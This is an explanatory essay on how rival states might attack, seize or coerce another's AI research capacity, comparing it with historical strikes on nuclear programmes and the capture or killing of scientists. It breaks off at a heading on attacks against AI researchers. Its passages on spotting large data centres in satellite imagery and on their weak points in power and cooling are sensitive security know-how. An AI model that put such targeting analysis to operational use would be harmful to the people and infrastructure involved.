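# Military seizure and sabotage of AI research capacity between rival states

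## What a rival state could attack, seize or coerce

A state's AI research capacity is what it needs to develop advanced artificial intelligence: skilled researchers, very large computing facilities, a supply of specialised chips, and the models and methods that earlier work has produced. Governments now see this capacity as a source of military and economic power, so one state might use force, covert action or threats against another's. Some of it has already been attacked in wars that began for other reasons. In 2026 Iran struck data centres in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's data centres.

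An attack meant specifically to stop a rival's AI programme would be new. A government's intelligence service might report that a rival is perhaps a year away from an AI system that would shift the balance of power between the two states, and that the government's own programme is well behind. The government could then spend more, bargain, wait and hope that the estimate is wrong, or act against the rival's programme.

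In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control the result. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival builds it and keeps control, it may gain enough power to nullify even a nuclear deterrent. If the rival loses control, every state is in danger. They expect some leaders facing this threat to consider sabotaging or attacking data centres, and they propose a deterrence regime based on the threat of such sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

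Whether an attack would achieve anything depends a great deal on which part of the programme it hits.

### The components of AI research capacity

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists the inputs that a state can build up and an adversary can degrade: chips, electricity, water, data sets and a skilled workforce. Its qualitative model maps how the inputs feed one another and where delays arise, but does not estimate how much damage the loss of any one would do. It helps the government in the example to divide the capacity slightly differently, by what an attacker could do with each part.

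| Component | What an attacker can do | How fast the owner can replace it | Who else depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Kill, detain, threaten or recruit them; nobody can copy them | Years, for senior people | Employers, universities, colleagues abroad |
| Data centres | Destroy, disable or threaten them; capture them only by holding the ground | One to four years to build anew; much less if the owner can rent elsewhere | Cloud customers, and other AI developers who rent there |
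| Chip supply | Destroy or blockade factories, cut off exports; capture factories, with doubtful prospects of running them | Years | Nearly every AI developer, probably including the attacker's own |
| Model weights | Copy, corrupt or delete them; threaten to publish them | Almost at once from a backup; months by training again | Businesses and people who use the model |
| Algorithmic know-how | Copy it; destroying it is close to impossible | The owner rarely loses it | The whole field |

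Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model if they have enough compute (the chips and facilities that perform the calculations). Stealing the weights is attractive to a state that wants to catch up, but it doesn't stop a rival, which still has its own copy. Deleting them works only if the attacker finds every backup. Algorithmic know-how, the accumulated knowledge of how to design and train models and of what has already failed, is even harder to take away because it is in code, papers and many people's heads.

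Researchers carry much of that know-how, and they are scarce. Clancy and Naugle treat skilled workers as an input that a state can create only with a delay and at high cost, although it can also recruit them abroad. Companies already compete for the best researchers without espionage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to top researchers while offering them enormous pay packages. (Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that produces most of the public figures on the computing behind AI.) A state with money could also hire a rival's researchers, and may well prefer that to using force.

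Chip supply is the component whose control is most concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. An attacker that wrecked this supply would hurt both itself and its rival, though perhaps not equally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's exposure to semiconductor supply shocks at 2.7 times that of the United States.

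Access to chips also affects how quickly a state can recover from the loss of a data centre. Construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to Epoch data in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power supply, including about $26 billion for servers and networking. Analysts usually count chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. The world's largest AI data centre holds about 1.5 million of these. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, in the form of Google's in-house chips. An American company that lost its biggest site would probably find the building and the power connection harder to replace than the chips, provided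 that it could outbid other buyers for them.

Ukraine has struck data centres where the Russian internet company Yandex ran supercomputers on American-designed chips. In *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026), Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations judges that Russia will be unable to replace them easily. China could replace lost chips more easily than Russia but less easily than the United States, so the same physical damage would probably set a Chinese programme back for longer than an American one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that smuggled chips may have made up roughly a third of China's total compute through 2025. High-bandwidth memory is one of the bottlenecks. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of this memory in 2028,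 its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### Training a model and running it

A developer trains an AI model by giving it data or tasks in batches. After each batch, the chips slightly adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, to improve its next attempt. One training run may use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each step builds on the last, so the chips have to exchange results continually, which favours putting them on one campus. The run produces a file containing the trained weights.

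Running a model, or inference, means loading its finished weights onto chips and answering requests. The requests are mostly independent of one another, so an operator can serve them from many sites and shift traffic when one site fails. Clancy and Naugle compare training to designing and prototyping an aircraft, and inference to flying the fleet every day.

Losing a site that serves customers costs the operator revenue and disrupts the customers' work for days, or harms them more seriously if they kept no copies of their data elsewhere. The Council on Foreign Relations article reports that after the Iranian strikes, Amazon could not recover data stored only at two of the sites, but most customers had restored their operations in other regions. Losing a training cluster may not interrupt service to any customer, but it delays the next model by the time the developer needs to find another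 cluster and redo any training done since the last copy saved elsewhere.

An attacker's choice of target depends on its aim. A government that fears the AI its rival will have next year would want to hit the sites that train new models, while one already at war with an enemy that uses AI to plan operations would want to hit the sites that run that AI.

The line between training models and running them is less clear in practice. Clancy and Naugle note that running AI agents, systems that pursue long tasks with little supervision, is now nearly as computationally intensive as training. Where a laboratory uses its present models to help build the next one, running them is part of research. Outsiders also often cannot tell which activity a building houses. Operators divide sites among users and change the allocation, and Epoch AI acknowledges that even after thorough analysis it sometimes does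 not know who uses a facility or how much of it they use. An attacker with good satellite pictures but no source inside the company might well destroy a site that served office software and leave the training run untouched.

A data centre's owner may not be the company using it. OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading American developers, rent most of their compute from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, Anthropic has also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor from xAI, a competitor now owned by SpaceX. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that many machines can be used remotely, so their location does not determine who uses them. A strike on one company's building may therefore mainly harm another company's research, or hospitals and banks in a third country. Who uses a data centre also matters under the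 law of war, which permits attacks only on military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage.

### Seizure, sabotage, coercion and deterrence

Seizure means taking control of a rival's people, facilities or models, either to use them or to keep them from the rival. The Soviet Union did this in 1946 by moving German rocket engineers east to work on its own missiles. Sabotage means damaging or degrading a rival's capacity, openly or covertly, without taking it over. The standard example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. Covert sabotage appeals to attackers because, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* observes, cyber intrusions and supply-chain disruption leave less evidence of who acted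 than a physical strike does.

Coercion means using harm, or the threat of it, to make a rival, a company or a person change what they do. In 2026 Iran threatened to destroy Stargate, a $30 billion data centre project in the United Arab Emirates. It never carried out the threat, but the Emirates are reportedly reviewing the plans for the site. The threat and the earlier strikes on other data centres may have achieved some of what an attack on Stargate itself would have, at much lower cost.

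A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival is not about to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered such an attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes that its rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967, though historians still argue over how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Politicians often use the terms interchangeably and tend to prefer "pre-emptive" because it sounds more like self-defence. The government in the opening example would be launching a preventive attack, because its rival is building something but is not expected to strike soon.

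Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. A developer that keeps copies of its weights in several places and can move a training run between sites gives an attacker less to gain from attacking any one site. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, as nuclear powers do when they promise to answer a nuclear strike in kind. It works only if the victim can identify the attacker. Denial also works against anonymous attackers, which is one reason it matters how computing is spread across sites.

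### Where the computing is

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked these as the five largest known AI data centres by the electrical capacity of their computing hardware. All are in the United States.

| Site | Owner | Power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX (xAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
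| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The five sites together account for 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 sites that Epoch covers, and those 99 hold perhaps 46% of the world's AI compute (Epoch's range is 30% to 79%). These figures are estimates and date quickly. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, New Carlisle still stood first and Colossus 2 had only 946 megawatts, though that exceeds San Diego's average draw of about 800. The same chart shows a Microsoft site in Wisconsin reaching about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months in power and every seven months in computing capacity. Developers want large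 sites because, as Epoch AI notes, more capacity in one place makes it easier to train more capable models.

Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. China's sites are much smaller than American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute and 170 megawatts of power.

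Nobody could stop American AI development by destroying one campus, or even five. Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of about 7% of all the AI compute that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and the world's stock has grown considerably since. A single company can be more vulnerable. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had access to a million H100-equivalents or somewhat more, and around 500,000 of them were at New Carlisle. An attacker targeting one laboratory's next model, and knowing where that laboratory trained, would face a much smaller task than one trying to cripple a whole country's AI development.

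A rival state would have little trouble finding large AI data centres. They give off so much heat that their cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, and they need backup generators and an electrical substation close by. Epoch AI's staff look for these features in commercial satellite images, then check the sites against public permit records. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the area and found buildings that resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. A state intelligence agency can presumably do better. Facilities below about 100 megawatts are harder to spot and may together hold a lot of compute, so a state that worried about attack could hide some of its capacity by spreading it across small sites, though training would be less convenient than in one place.

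Large sites are hard to defend once an attacker has found them, because they cover a lot of ground and can't be moved. The planners of Stargate in the Emirates first envisaged a campus of ten square miles, a large area for air defences to cover. An attacker can also stop the work without destroying the chips, because a site that loses power or cooling has to shut down. The chips need uninterrupted electricity, and server racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts, as training racks commonly do, need liquid cooling.

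The data centres that came under fire in 2026 were within range of an enemy already at war, but the biggest American sites are deep inside a nuclear-armed country, thousands of kilometres from any likely attacker. A missile strike on Colossus 2, in Tennessee, would be an attack on the American homeland, and the attacker would have to expect retaliation far out of proportion to the value of the chips. Distance and the fear of retaliation protect the site far better than its walls do, but they do much less against an intruder on its network or a disloyal employee.

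## Attacks on nuclear programmes and the delay they caused

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best-documented attacks on a rival's strategic research. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when one state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a state without nuclear weapons. The attackers usually hoped to delay the target's programme. The delay is hard to measure because it is the gap between when the target got a bomb and when it would have got one without the attack. Germany and Iraq never built a bomb, and Iran has never tested one. Estimates therefore rest on how long the target took to restore what it had lost and on what it did next.

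### Vemork, 1943 to 1944

German physicists in the Second World War chose a reactor design that needed heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for a chain reaction to run in ordinary uranium. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway. The Allies wanted to cut off the supply before it could help Germany build a bomb.

A British commando raid on the German-controlled heavy water plant in Norway failed in 1942. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water, but Germany had the plant working again within months. That November, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it, which Fuhrmann says set production back by a few more months. Germany then tried to move the remaining heavy water and equipment out of Norway. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying them across Lake Tinn, killing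 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

No single attack set back Germany's heavy water production by more than a few months. The campaign worked because the Allies repeatedly attacked a plant that Germany couldn't replace. In the spring of 1945 the Germans were still short of heavy water, and their last experimental reactor failed to sustain a chain reaction. The attacks delayed a reactor but probably didn't delay a bomb, because the German authorities had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. They had continued the work only as modest research, which the Allies did not know.

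### Osirak, 1981

Iraq bought the Osirak reactor from France in 1976 and described it as a scientific facility. Israel's government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for weapons. Iranian aircraft slightly damaged the reactor in September 1980, at the start of the Iran-Iraq War, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981. Israel attacked before the reactor had started up because bombing a working reactor could have released radioactive material. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and the UN Security Council condemned it in Resolution 487.

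Iraq never got the reactor back because France refused to help its nuclear programme after Israel's raid. *Operation Opera Redux*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls the raid a success by Israel's own justification but arguably a strategic failure for Israel's longer-term security.

The case for calling the attack on Osirak a failure rests mainly on what Iraq did next. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources to reconstruct the programme, concludes that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Her 2011 brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant Osirak to give its scientists the know-how they would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors, not to produce plutonium for weapons. Osirak was under international inspection, and France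 could have stopped supplying fuel if it had caught Iraq making plutonium illegally.

After the raid, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. This route was harder and slower, and Iraq ran the programme very inefficiently, but by the 1991 Gulf War the country was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. Defenders of the raid can fairly argue that forcing Iraq onto a slower route was itself a delay, and Braut-Hegghammer calls the effects mixed. The two sides disagree about what Saddam Hussein would have done with an intact reactor, which nobody can know. But if Braut-Hegghammer is right about the sources, it is hard to credit the raid with keeping Iraq from a bomb, because the programme that nearly produced one began in response to the raid.

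The raid also made later attacks harder. The United States bombed numerous Iraqi nuclear facilities in 1991, but many bombs missed, and some plants escaped because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors found and dismantled much of the programme after the war.

Israel's 2007 raid on a Syrian reactor at al-Kibar had a clearer result. Syria, which was building the reactor with North Korean help, bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have tried again. In her brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that such cases differ because the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has come. A state at the beginning may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a supplier. A state that has already mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has a greater stake in continuing, and the attack gives it another reason to want a deterrent. She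 presents this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz used thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the kind of uranium needed for reactor fuel or bombs. The Stuxnet computer worm interfered with the equipment that controlled them, so that centrifuges broke while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. It was meant to slow enrichment without an air raid. Analysts generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never acknowledged it.

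According to a press report quoted in the online essay *Stuxnet*, Iran lost roughly a fifth of its centrifuges. American officials told reporters that the malware and related operations had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. Sceptics replied that Iran replaced the broken centrifuges and that its stock of enriched uranium kept growing throughout 2010. The delay was therefore probably shorter than the officials believed, though the stock might have grown faster without the sabotage.

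*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, describes Stuxnet as the first network attack known to have caused physical damage across a border. Lindsay argues that malware that reliably breaks machinery is complicated to build, which makes attack harder and defence more feasible than people assumed, and gives stronger states a marginal further advantage over weaker ones. Some commentators had taken Stuxnet as proof of nearly the opposite, that weak states could now threaten strong ones cheaply. Lindsay also argues that cyber operations appeal most when deterrence is intact, because a state that is unwilling to risk open war has a reason to choose a quiet method and keep the damage modest.

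In a later talk at the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay treated Stuxnet as one part of a series of covert campaigns over two decades, which makes its separate contribution even harder to estimate. Iran continued to enrich uranium and expanded its cyber forces, and American officials blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks in the following years.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

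Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and its attacks also killed nuclear scientists. On 22 June the United States struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. It used its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. Both governments said they were acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

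President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. Reuters (2025) observed on the same day that they would test the widely held view that force can delay a nuclear programme but cannot stop a state determined to build a bomb. Official estimates of the delay soon differed. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put it at months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that it was probably closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought that Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. These estimates partly measure different things, since restarting a few centrifuges takes much less time than restoring an industry.

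Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar and then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA. Inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The attackers had wrecked the plants that enriched this uranium, but they could not show what had happened to it.

In 2026 Iran was again at war with the United States and Israel, during which it struck the Gulf data centres. Whatever delay the 2025 attack caused, it did not settle the conflict. Because of the new war, nobody will be able to measure how quickly Iran would have recovered from the 2025 attack alone.

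In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps had foreseen much of the difficulty. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one place, but Iran had spread its programme over many sites and might have secret ones, as Fordow had been until 2009. Iran also depended less on foreign suppliers and had the trained people to rebuild. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack was less likely than the press implied, partly because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. That reason was weaker by June 2025, because the two countries had exchanged direct strikes twice in 2024.

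### What predicts an attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps based that forecast on a dataset they had built for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009). It covers every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear infrastructure of a state without nuclear weapons. They counted a plan as serious if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised force, argued for it in private, or asked another government to help. The abandoned plans matter because strikes have been rare and a list of strikes alone would not show how often governments came close.

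A history of violent conflict between the two states made an attack much more likely. In the 2010 journal version, the coefficient for this factor is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. Chance alone would produce such a result less than once in a hundred times. Fox and colleagues obtained the same figures in 2020 by rerunning the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases. States were also much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian country. At the time of Fuhrmann's survey, every non-nuclear state that had been struck was undemocratic, although Australia, Britain, France and India, all democracies, had considered building a bomb or built one.

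Attacks in peacetime were rare. By 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps had counted only two since 1941, Osirak and al-Kibar, both by Israel against countries it had fought more than once. A looser definition of peacetime would add the American missile strike on an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993 and the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998. Most other attacks took place during wars already under way, as at Vemork.

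Surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. States that felt sufficiently threatened were willing to attack despite serious consequences. Fear of these consequences does seem to have influenced some individual decisions. Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute, and Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials feared condemnation abroad. George W. Bush decided against a US strike on al-Kibar because he expected "severe blowback". Perhaps such fears decide close cases without having a visible effect across a whole dataset. None of the targets in the data could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, so we can infer little from the finding about an attack on a country that could.

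### The rejected plans against China

The United States spent several years considering an attack on China's nuclear programme before deciding against it. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified documents. President Kennedy feared that a nuclear-armed China would threaten American interests throughout Asia. According to one of his officials, he wondered aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities, since "they've only got a couple".

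Kennedy's advisers first sought Soviet help, but Nikita Khrushchev refused. They then examined what the United States could do without it, including a raid by commandos from Taiwan. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff finished a plan for a conventional air attack. The plan needed so many sorties that the Chiefs suggested looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most thorough analysis and found strong reasons not to attack. In April 1964 he estimated that destroying the facilities would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably start again, put new plants underground and strengthen its air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States could not be sure that it had found all the targets. In a study the year before, Johnson had already questioned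 the reason for attacking, concluding that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of military power in Asia because American forces would remain far stronger and Chinese leaders were cautious.

In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it would be better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. Johnson, who was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, agreed. A final approach to the Soviet Union failed, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

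The test showed how poor the intelligence had been. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had focused on what they thought was a plutonium reactor at Baotou. China's bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Robert Johnson, relying on faulty data, had written that the plant might be impossible to complete, yet it had been producing suitable uranium since January. By the summer of 1964, a successful raid on Baotou alone would not have affected the material for the first bomb.

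The planners' change of mind about what a Chinese bomb would do is as relevant to AI as the obstacles they found. Robert Johnson expected a Chinese bomb to be unwelcome but tolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to give its owner overwhelming power, and a government that believes this has a stronger motive to attack than one that thinks it could tolerate a rival's success.

### What carries over to AI

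Vemork, Osirak and al-Kibar were each a bottleneck, a single plant that a nuclear programme needed to continue on its existing path. No American data centre is a bottleneck for the whole country, and the closest equivalent to Vemork is TSMC's chip production in Taiwan. A strike on one laboratory's largest training site would give an advantage to its domestic competitors as well as to the attacker.

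China is somewhat easier to compare with the earlier targets. After the Osirak raid, France refused to help Iraq, which then faced a supplier's embargo as well as the physical damage. American export controls on chips already put China in a similar position, but China has its own chip industry and many trained researchers, which makes it more like Iran in 2025 than Iraq in 1981.

Osirak was as visible as a large data centre, yet Israel and Iraq disagreed about its purpose. After an attack, even the location of the work might become uncertain. Iraq moved its programme into secret facilities, and American officials expected China to build underground if attacked. If an AI developer dispersed its work after an attack, its rival would likewise know less about its progress than before.

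Civilian use did not protect nuclear facilities. Iraq repeatedly bombed the power station that Iran was building at Bushehr, and inspections at Osirak did not reassure Israel. Fuhrmann argues that rivals with a history of conflict tend to assume the worst about technology that has both civilian and military uses. Rival states would be just as suspicious of a commercial AI data centre. Attacking one could do much more harm to outsiders, though, because a large cloud site may already be serving thousands of businesses in many countries, whereas Osirak had not yet started up.

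The comparison with AI is weakest for the product itself, because model weights can be copied. The heavy water that sank in a lake was permanently lost, and Germany had no other plant to make more. Iran may have saved its enriched uranium by moving it, but could not duplicate it. An AI developer with a backup of its model weights would still have its current model after an attack on its data centres, even if it lacked the compute to run it widely or train the next one.

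A short delay could matter more in AI than it did in the nuclear cases. A delay of four or five years did not seem enough to justify attacking China in 1964, because China would still get the bomb and the United States would still have far more nuclear weapons. If two states were months apart in a race to build an AI system that would give the winner a lasting advantage, a delay of a few months might decide which of them won. If no system gives such an advantage, the attacker would gain a few months' lead, and its rival would remain hostile long afterwards.

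The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, unlike any of the states in Fuhrmann and Kreps's dataset when they were attacked. Research published by the Rising Powers Initiative finds that the risk of attack in disputes of all kinds rises as a state gets closer to building a nuclear weapon and drops sharply once it has one. Even so, the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, though they landed nowhere near it. But no state has carried out a successful air raid on the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed rival. A government that wanted to slow a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme would have strong reasons to prefer cyber sabotage closer to Stuxnet, and would probably have to accept a delay as small and uncertain as the one at Natanz.

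## Scientists as targets: capture, killing and detention

While the Allies were attacking Germany's supply of heavy water, they were also preparing to capture its physicists. From late 1943 the Alsos mission, a team of American and British soldiers, intelligence officers and scientists, followed the Allied armies through Italy, France and Germany to find out how far German nuclear research had gone. Papers the team found in Strasbourg in November 1944 indicated that Germany was far from building a bomb. The team kept searching because the United States also wanted to keep the scientists and their materials away from the Soviet Union.

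In April 1945 an American task force hurried into a part of south-west Germany that the Allies had assigned to the French army. It dismantled the last German experimental reactor, at Haigerloch, and detained physicists who had worked on the programme. American planners had intended to bomb any German nuclear site that their troops could not reach first, to keep the equipment and the people from the Soviet Union.

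Britain then held ten of the scientists, including Werner Heisenberg and Otto Hahn, at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, from July 1945 to January 1946. They faced no charges and lived comfortably, but hidden microphones recorded their conversations. When news of Hiroshima reached them in August, several refused to believe it at first. When Heisenberg first tried to explain the bomb to his colleagues, he greatly overestimated how much uranium it needed. The British never put the ten to work, but they gained good evidence of how little Germany had achieved and kept the men away from other employers for half a year.

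### Paperclip and Osoaviakhim

The United States wanted to employ Germany's rocket engineers. Operation Overcast, which began in July 1945 and later became Operation Paperclip, brought more than 1,600 German scientists, engineers and technicians to America by 1959. They signed contracts, but many had poor alternatives, such as internment or life under Soviet occupation. American troops also ordered specialists in Saxony and Thuringia to leave with their families, often at a day's notice, before handing the regions to Soviet forces in the summer of 1945. This evacuation eventually took in an estimated 1,800 specialists and 3,700 relatives, most of whom never went to America.

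Before dawn on 22 October 1946, Soviet troops and police went to the homes of German specialists in Berlin and the Soviet zone and forced them onto trains to the Soviet Union. The operation, called Osoaviakhim, moved more than 2,500 specialists and about 4,000 family members. Most stayed in the Soviet Union for years.

Paperclip's best-known recruits, Wernher von Braun and his team, had surrendered to the Americans by choice. They later developed the Redstone missile and led the design of the Saturn V rocket, which carried astronauts to the Moon. The Soviet Union gained less from its German rocket engineers. They greatly shortened the time Soviet engineers needed to understand the V-2 missile and put a copy, the R-1, into production. But the Soviet authorities made little use of the Germans after 1947, and historians generally regard their influence on later Soviet rockets as marginal.

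German specialists contributed to uranium production and isotope separation in the Soviet nuclear programme, and several won state prizes for their work. But the clearest saving of time came from captured uranium, which the Soviets themselves said brought their bomb forward by at least a year.

### Why captors wanted people as well as papers

Both governments had captured rockets and documents, but they also wanted the engineers because much technical skill is tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and have not written down, often because they could not fully put it into words. An engineer who has tested dozens of rocket motors may recognise from the sound of one that it is about to fail, which a newcomer could not learn from a drawing of the motor.

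In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using published articles alone. The laboratories that built a working laser had all been in contact with people who had already made one.

Tacit knowledge passes between people who work together, which helps explain why Soviet engineers, after two years of building V-2s alongside the Germans, had learned most of what the Germans could teach them about that missile. To learn more, the Soviet Union would have had to give the Germans a real part in designing new missiles, and it did not trust them enough. A captor also depends on its captives' cooperation, since it cannot easily tell when an expert is holding something back.

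Some of an AI developer's algorithmic know-how is tacit as well. Training a large model can go wrong in ways that no paper describes, and researchers learn which warning signs matter by training several. A rival that obtained a laboratory's code would still benefit from having someone who knew why it was written that way.

### The killing of Iranian nuclear scientists

A state that cannot capture a rival's experts can still try to deprive the rival of them. Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four Iranians whom reports linked to the nuclear programme, and wounded a fifth, the physicist Fereydoon Abbasi. The press first described one of the dead, Darioush Rezaeinejad, as a physics professor, but he turned out to be a postgraduate student of electrical engineering who worked at a national security research facility.

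Iran blamed Israel and the United States for the killings. The American government denied any part in them, and Israel neither confirmed nor denied involvement, although American officials reportedly confirmed that Israel was involved. Israel is said to have stopped the campaign in 2013 under pressure from Washington, which was negotiating with Iran. In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work.

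In June 2025 Israel killed scientists openly. Its strikes on the first day killed at least nine, including Abbasi, who had survived the earlier attempt. Israel killed more than a dozen senior academics during that war, according to the CNN report *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe* (Salem and Shalev, 2026).

The killings resumed in the war that began in February 2026. The first strikes killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, chairman of SPND, the defence research organisation Fakhrizadeh had founded. A later strike killed its head of research, Ali Fouladvand, and eight other people. Israel had also widened its range of targets. An Israeli security source told Salem and Shalev that "every link in the nuclear production chain is a target", including laboratory staff, libraries, archives and the people who might replace the dead. Mohammad Reza Kia, who was killed in March,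 had little public record beyond a few research papers and a period as a doctoral student. No reliable count of the scientists killed in 2026 is available.

The stated purpose of the killings was to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, but it is hard to show that they helped. Iran kept enriching uranium. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, the Iranian parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20%, and by April 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%. However, many of the dead had worked on designing an explosive device, which is a separate task, and growth in the uranium stockpile is a poor measure of how the killings affected that work. American intelligence agencies had found no evidence that Iran was trying to build a weapon. If they were right, the killings reduced Iran's ability to start such an effort, but nobody could observe a delay because no effort was under way.

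In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise reaching black market*, Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, says the full effect of the killings is unclear. He expects Iran to fill the vacant posts but to struggle to replace the experience, and thinks fear may make successors less willing to take part. His colleagues have identified at least eleven sites related to weapons work that have been attacked since 2024, so any delay would have several causes. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warns in the same report that Iranian scientists might sell their expertise abroad if the state became unstable.

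Nicole Grajewski, who studies Iran's nuclear programme at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that after the war Iran could in theory rush to build a weapon and succeed within one to two years. She based this on Iran's remaining uranium and the technical knowledge it had built up over decades. By then attackers had been killing Iranian scientists for sixteen years. The killings probably made a bomb harder to build, but if Grajewski is right, enough knowledge survived to build a simple one.

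### Has anyone attacked AI researchers?

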